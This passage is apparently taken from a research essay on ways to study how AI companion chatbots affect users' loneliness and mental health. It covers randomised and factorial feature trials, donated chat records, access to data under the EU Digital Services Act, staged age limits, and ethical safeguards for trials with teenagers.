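| Difference in uptake | Difference between the whole groups (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.20 | 392 |
| 60 points | 0.12 | 1,090 |
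| 40 points | 0.08 | 2,450 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 9,800 |

Halving the uptake quadruples the number of people a trial needs, so it is worth spending money to find volunteers who are keen to try a companion. Adjusting for loneliness at the start also reduces the number needed. If loneliness scores six months apart correlate at 0.6, it falls from 2,450 to about 1,570 per group. If one person in five then drops out, the researchers need to recruit about 1,960 per group.

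The researchers have to keep everyone in the comparison, even though analysing only the people who accepted the offer would save money, because those people may have been lonelier to begin with. They then divide the difference in loneliness between the two groups by the difference in uptake, as in the 2020 Facebook trial. Here, 0.08 / 0.40 recovers the 0.2 SD effect on people who used a companion because of the offer. This works only if the offer has no effect on loneliness except through use. If having to wait disappointed people and made them lonelier, the companion would look better than it was.

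With 2,450 people per group and no adjustment, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on users would extend about 0.14 SD either side of the estimate. If the result is near zero, anyone who predicted an average harm or benefit of 0.2 SD should therefore drop that prediction. Such a result would not rule out an effect of 0.1 SD. It also would not rule out a larger effect on people who look for a companion without being offered one, because the trial leaves them out.

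Zhao and colleagues warn that trials of starting to use AI will become harder to run as non-users become scarce. This is probably less of a problem so far for trials of companions than for trials of assistants. Two-thirds of the 2,028 British participants questioned by Kirk and colleagues had not used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. But people in the waiting group might turn to ChatGPT for the same purpose, so researchers need to ask participants about their use of every kind of chatbot.

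Six months may also be too short. In Zhao's trial of going without AI, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily hours of use made no difference to the fall. This may be because some effects take a long time to develop, although people who signed up early may also differ from those who signed up later. Running both a trial of starting and a trial of stopping would provide better evidence than either alone.

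### Changing features inside a product

Researchers at Google DeepMind have already tested chatbot memory in a randomised experiment. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days went on, by about the same amount in all three groups.

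The trial also shows how easily researchers can change two things at once. After the first conversation, people with the memory version were 0.35 SD less inclined to take its advice than those with the plain version, even though the chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest the cause may be the instructions on how to personalise replies, which only the personalised versions had. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would have to give every version the same instructions.

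Testing only the extremes of a feature can mislead too. Kirk's team used five levels of warmth, and people became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, not to the warmest. Features and topics can reinforce each other. The team estimated one extra person with signs of dependency for every 11 people when warmth was combined with emotional conversation, and one for every 23 with warmth alone.

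A factorial trial can test several features and their combinations on the same group of users. For each user, the company's software independently turns memory, warmth, agreement and break reminders on or off at random, with equal odds, which produces 16 versions of the product. About half of users get a chatbot with memory, and they are as likely as everyone else to get each of the other features. Researchers can therefore use everyone's answers to estimate the effect of each feature.

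A factorial trial would need about 12,500 people in total to detect an effect of 0.05 SD, while four separate trials would need about 50,000. The factorial trial would also need about 50,000 to detect a 0.05 SD difference in memory's effect between warm and cool versions. Few universities could recruit so many people, but a large chatbot company could do it in an afternoon.

The company would have to operate the software, but outside analysts should choose the outcomes and hold the data. Like the academics in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram study, they should have the final say over the analysis and the text. They should register every feature test before it starts, so that the company can't publish only the ones it likes. They should also measure well-being with a questionnaire, because time spent in the app and user ratings can be misleading. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose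 between chatbots, they mostly preferred the agreeable one.

Researchers can run small versions of these trials without a company's help. Masiello (2025), in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, points out that they can build their own chatbot for a study, whereas a social network built for a study would be useless until participants' friends had joined. Masiello, whose firm works for several AI companies, suggests testing whether break reminders lead people to take breaks and whether the breaks benefit them. Participants may care less about a researcher's chatbot than about one they have used for a year, so a null result from a study using the researcher's chatbot would be weaker evidence.

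The main weakness of feature trials is that they compare one chatbot with another. Adding a group without a chatbot helps, but its members need a comparable activity. In Ibrahim's trial, that group completed only the first and last surveys, while the others had 12 conversations and answered questions after each. A difference between the groups could come from the chatbot or from three weeks of thinking about personal problems.

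Trials that vary individual chatbot features could still change minds about what to regulate. Suppose users became more satisfied with their friends when a chatbot agreed with them less, but making it less warm had no effect. Campaigners who want chatbots to seem less human would then have reason to focus on reducing flattery.

### Linking donated chats to repeated surveys

A trial's average result doesn't show which users are at risk or what they were talking about. To find out, researchers can ask people to donate their chat records and answer the same short survey every month. European data protection law gives users the right to a copy of their data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect conversation histories. Mansfield's team recommend this approach and note that California and Japan have similar laws.

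They also suggest adding records of technology use to existing cohort studies, such as the American ABCD study. Its researchers measured the children's mental health years before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots can't have influenced those early scores.

People who donate their chat histories are unusual, however. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes a project in which 767 of 2,884 ChatGPT users (27%) completed the study and donated their histories. Keeping people in a study is also hard. In Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users, 37% returned after a year, and 108 of those 439 people had stopped using chatbots. If the same donation and return rates applied to a new study, 10,000 invitations would yield about 990 people with both chat records and a survey a year later.

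The choice to donate can create a false link between chatbot use and unhappiness. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier survey of Character.AI users, people who used chatbots more intensively were less likely to donate their chats, and so were people with higher well-being. Suppose there are 400 users, and heavy and light users are equally happy (the numbers are invented):

| | Happy users | Happy users who donate | Unhappy users | Unhappy users who donate | Share of donors who are happy |
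|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 100 | 25 | 100 | 40 | 38% |
| Heavy users | 100 | 10 | 100 | 25 | 29% |

Among the donors, heavy users seem less happy, even though use and happiness are unrelated in the full group. The Character.AI study used a statistical correction for this, but such corrections rely on assumptions about why people donate. Surveying everyone before asking for chats at least shows how donors differ from people who don't donate.

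Privacy protections can also leave gaps in the data. The Character.AI users could delete sensitive passages before uploading their chats. This is fair to them, but the missing passages may be the ones most relevant to mental health. Researchers could ask donors to replace a deleted passage with a one-word label for its subject.

The consent form quoted in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) promised to keep no link between a donor and the donated history. This made donors harder to identify, but they couldn't have their histories deleted later. A study with monthly surveys has to keep a link, which would also let people withdraw. The link should preferably be coded and held by a separate organisation.

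Chat records can contain private information about people other than the user, as when someone asks for advice about her sister's drinking. Masiello argues that these records are easier to share than social media data because they involve nobody but the user, but this is true only in the sense that no other person writes them.

The design's main weakness is that users still choose when to chat and what about. Comparison groups can help. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used social media posts to compare companion users with several other groups, and found no systematic difference in their trends before the users started using companions. That can't rule out the effect of another event that happened just as they started.

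A pattern in the donors' records would be convincing only if it also appeared in records that weren't used to find it. Researchers could search half of the records for the kinds of conversations that tend to precede a worse month, write down what they found, and then check it in the other half. If the pattern held up, they would know which users to study next, and could test what caused it by running a trial that varies chatbot features among those users.

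### What European law may make available

Researchers might soon get data from chatbot companies as well as records donated by users. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. The law firm Burges Salmon says OpenAI must now assess risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, and give vetted independent researchers access to data. The firm puts the deadline in January 2027, four months after notification, but *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts it at the end of November.

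The access may be narrower than researchers would like. Slaughter and May, another law firm, notes that it comes with safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets. It may also be limited because the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the new duties cover the search function specifically. It is therefore unclear whether researchers could request data on conversations in which someone confided in ChatGPT and it did not use search.

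These rules don't cover smaller companion apps. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) gives the threshold as 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Even full access to OpenAI's records wouldn't show how lonely anyone was. The records might be most useful for checking whether people who donate their chat histories are typical users. If 3% of all users' conversations were about personal problems, but 9% of donors' were, researchers would know that their donors were unusual.

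### Introducing age limits in stages

Masiello reports that a few legislative proposals in the United States would ban minors from conversational chatbots altogether. If such a ban took effect everywhere on the same day, researchers would, as in Australia, have no exempt children of the same age for comparison.

A government could instead divide the country into 12 regions and draw lots to decide when the limit starts in each. It would start in three regions, then in three more every six months. Until it reached the last group, researchers could compare children in regions with the limit to children of the same age in regions without it. As with the Bradford year groups, adding regions would improve the comparison more than surveying more children in each.

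A study of restrictions should first measure whether children's use falls at all. Mansfield's team cite research suggesting that South Korea's night-time ban on online games for under-16s, which ran from 2011 to 2021, had no effect. They also cite a study suggesting that China's limit of three hours of gaming a week had not reduced heavy play.

Low compliance makes effects on well-being hard to detect, just as low uptake does in a trial of free subscriptions. If a limit reduced the share of children using companions by 10 percentage points, and stopping changed a child's distress by 0.2 SD, average distress would change by 0.02 SD. To detect that, researchers would need about 39,200 children in each group, and more after allowing for similarities among children in the same region. Routine school surveys and hospital records could cover that many, but a specially recruited panel probably couldn't.

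Children might also borrow an older sister's account, or switch from an app that checks ages to one that doesn't. Researchers would have to ask about all AI use, not just use of the restricted products. They should also ask where children turned for support instead, because a limit would affect a child who went to a school counsellor very differently from one who had nobody.

A lottery makes some children wait 18 months for a rule that might protect them, and makes others the first to lose a chatbot that might be helping them. It is a fair way to decide when nobody knows whether the chatbots are helping or harming. Companies could use much shorter delays. Character.AI, for example, could have closed open-ended chat for randomly chosen groups of under-18 accounts a few weeks apart. Comparing teenagers who had lost access with those who still had it would then have shown how much of the distress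 came from losing a companion rather than from everything else that month.

If use fell by half in the regions with the limit but distress and self-harm did not fall compared with the waiting regions, supporters of the limit would need a different justification, such as protecting children from sexual content. If self-harm clearly fell, opponents who had predicted that losing support from chatbots would be dangerous should change their minds.

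### Joint protocols between opponents

Researchers who disagree could run one of these studies together. Beforehand, a critic and a defender of companion chatbots would write down the main outcome, the group they cared about, and what each would conclude from every possible result. They would name one main analysis and register every other analysis that either considered defensible, to be run as a specification curve. A statistician from neither side would hold the data, and both would publish the results whatever they were.

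The smallest effect that matters is the most important thing to settle. Suppose the two sides agreed on 0.1 SD. If the whole confidence interval showed a harm larger than that, the defender of chatbots would concede. If the whole interval lay between a harm of 0.1 SD and a benefit of 0.1 SD, both sides would accept that the average effect was too small to matter. If the interval crossed either limit, they would have to say the trial had not settled the question.

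Ruling out small effects takes more people than detecting large ones. In the trial of free subscriptions, if uptake differed by 40 percentage points between groups, the two opponents would need about 13,100 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.1 SD on users, assuming the true effect was zero. That is more than five times the 2,450 per group needed to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. If they could recruit only 2,450 per group, they should state in advance that a null result would leave part of their disagreement unresolved.

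Existing trials have used a much larger threshold. Akbulut's team set 0.30 SD as their smallest effect of interest and aimed for 380 people per group. Zhao's team also planned to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, then found one of 0.10 SD. A threshold of 0.3 SD keeps a trial affordable, but it is five times the effect of leaving Facebook, which is high for something that hundreds of millions of people use.

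Even a careful plan may need changing. Akbulut's team registered a separate analysis for each kind of adviser, such as a friend or a chatbot, but later combined the analyses to compare the advisers directly. They disclosed the change and gave a good reason for it. Opponents are less likely to trust each other's reasons, so their protocol should also specify what they will do if, for example, more people drop out of one group than the other.

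### When the model changes during a study

According to the University of Cambridge, Matias warns that technology products can change every day or week, and that research may be out of date before it is finished. Researchers can use the same version of a model throughout a trial, as Ibrahim's and Kirk's teams did, but the results will still become outdated.

The alternative is to study a live product and track its changes. Suppose the old model makes users lonelier by 0.2 SD, the new one has no effect, and the company switches halfway through the study. The study would find an average effect of 0.1 SD, which is wrong for both models. If researchers recruited people in weekly batches and recorded which version each person used, they could estimate the two effects separately, though less precisely. They should also run the groups they are comparing at the same time, so that an update doesn't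 affect only one group.

A cooperative company could turn a model update into a randomised trial by keeping a random tenth of its users on the old model for a few weeks.

Researchers could also apply old results to new models by using the scores that Kirk's team gave 100 models for relationship-seeking behaviour. The typical model from 2025 scored about halfway between the team's unaltered chatbot and the moderately warm one that people became most attached to. When a company releases a new model, researchers could score it on the same 100 test prompts and use the trial's results to estimate how attached people would become to it.

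That estimate would be a forecast, because two models with the same score might be warm in different ways. A short trial every year could test the forecast. The living reviews that Mansfield's team propose could then group studies by how the chatbots behaved, since ChatGPT in 2024 and in 2026 are different treatments.

### Trials with children

Mansfield's team want random assignment only where it is ethical and practical, and suggest testing content filters or lessons in digital skills. Giving a 13-year-old her first companion chatbot for research would be hard to justify while courts are considering whether chatbots contributed to teenagers' deaths. Adding a protection to a chatbot she already uses would be much easier to defend, provided the comparison group keeps every existing safeguard. A trial of free subscriptions could start with 18- and 19-year-olds, and researchers could consider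 younger teenagers only if the results were reassuring.

Consent is difficult because researchers normally need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. A 15-year-old who talks to a chatbot because she can't talk to her parents is unlikely to ask them to sign a consent form, so the trial would miss some of the teenagers it most needs to include. Where the law allows, an ethics committee could let older teenagers consent for themselves to a low-risk study, such as a trial of break reminders.

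Someone also has to respond if a child writes about suicide, so the researchers should tell children beforehand that an adult may read their messages. The children may then write less. The trial would also measure the effect of a supervised chatbot, which may be safer than the ones they use at home, but this loss of realism is worth accepting to protect the children.

A pilot can catch some problems before any child takes part. Akbulut's team ran a two-day pilot with 119 people, noticed that the chatbot sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, and changed its instructions before the main study. A trial with teenagers should also have an independent board that sees the results as they arrive and can stop the trial.

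Companies already change the chatbots that children use, often for everyone at once and without a comparison group. Some parents will dislike the idea of experimenting on children, but a well-run trial would require consent from both the child and her parents, have someone watching for harm, and give a board the power to switch off the new version.
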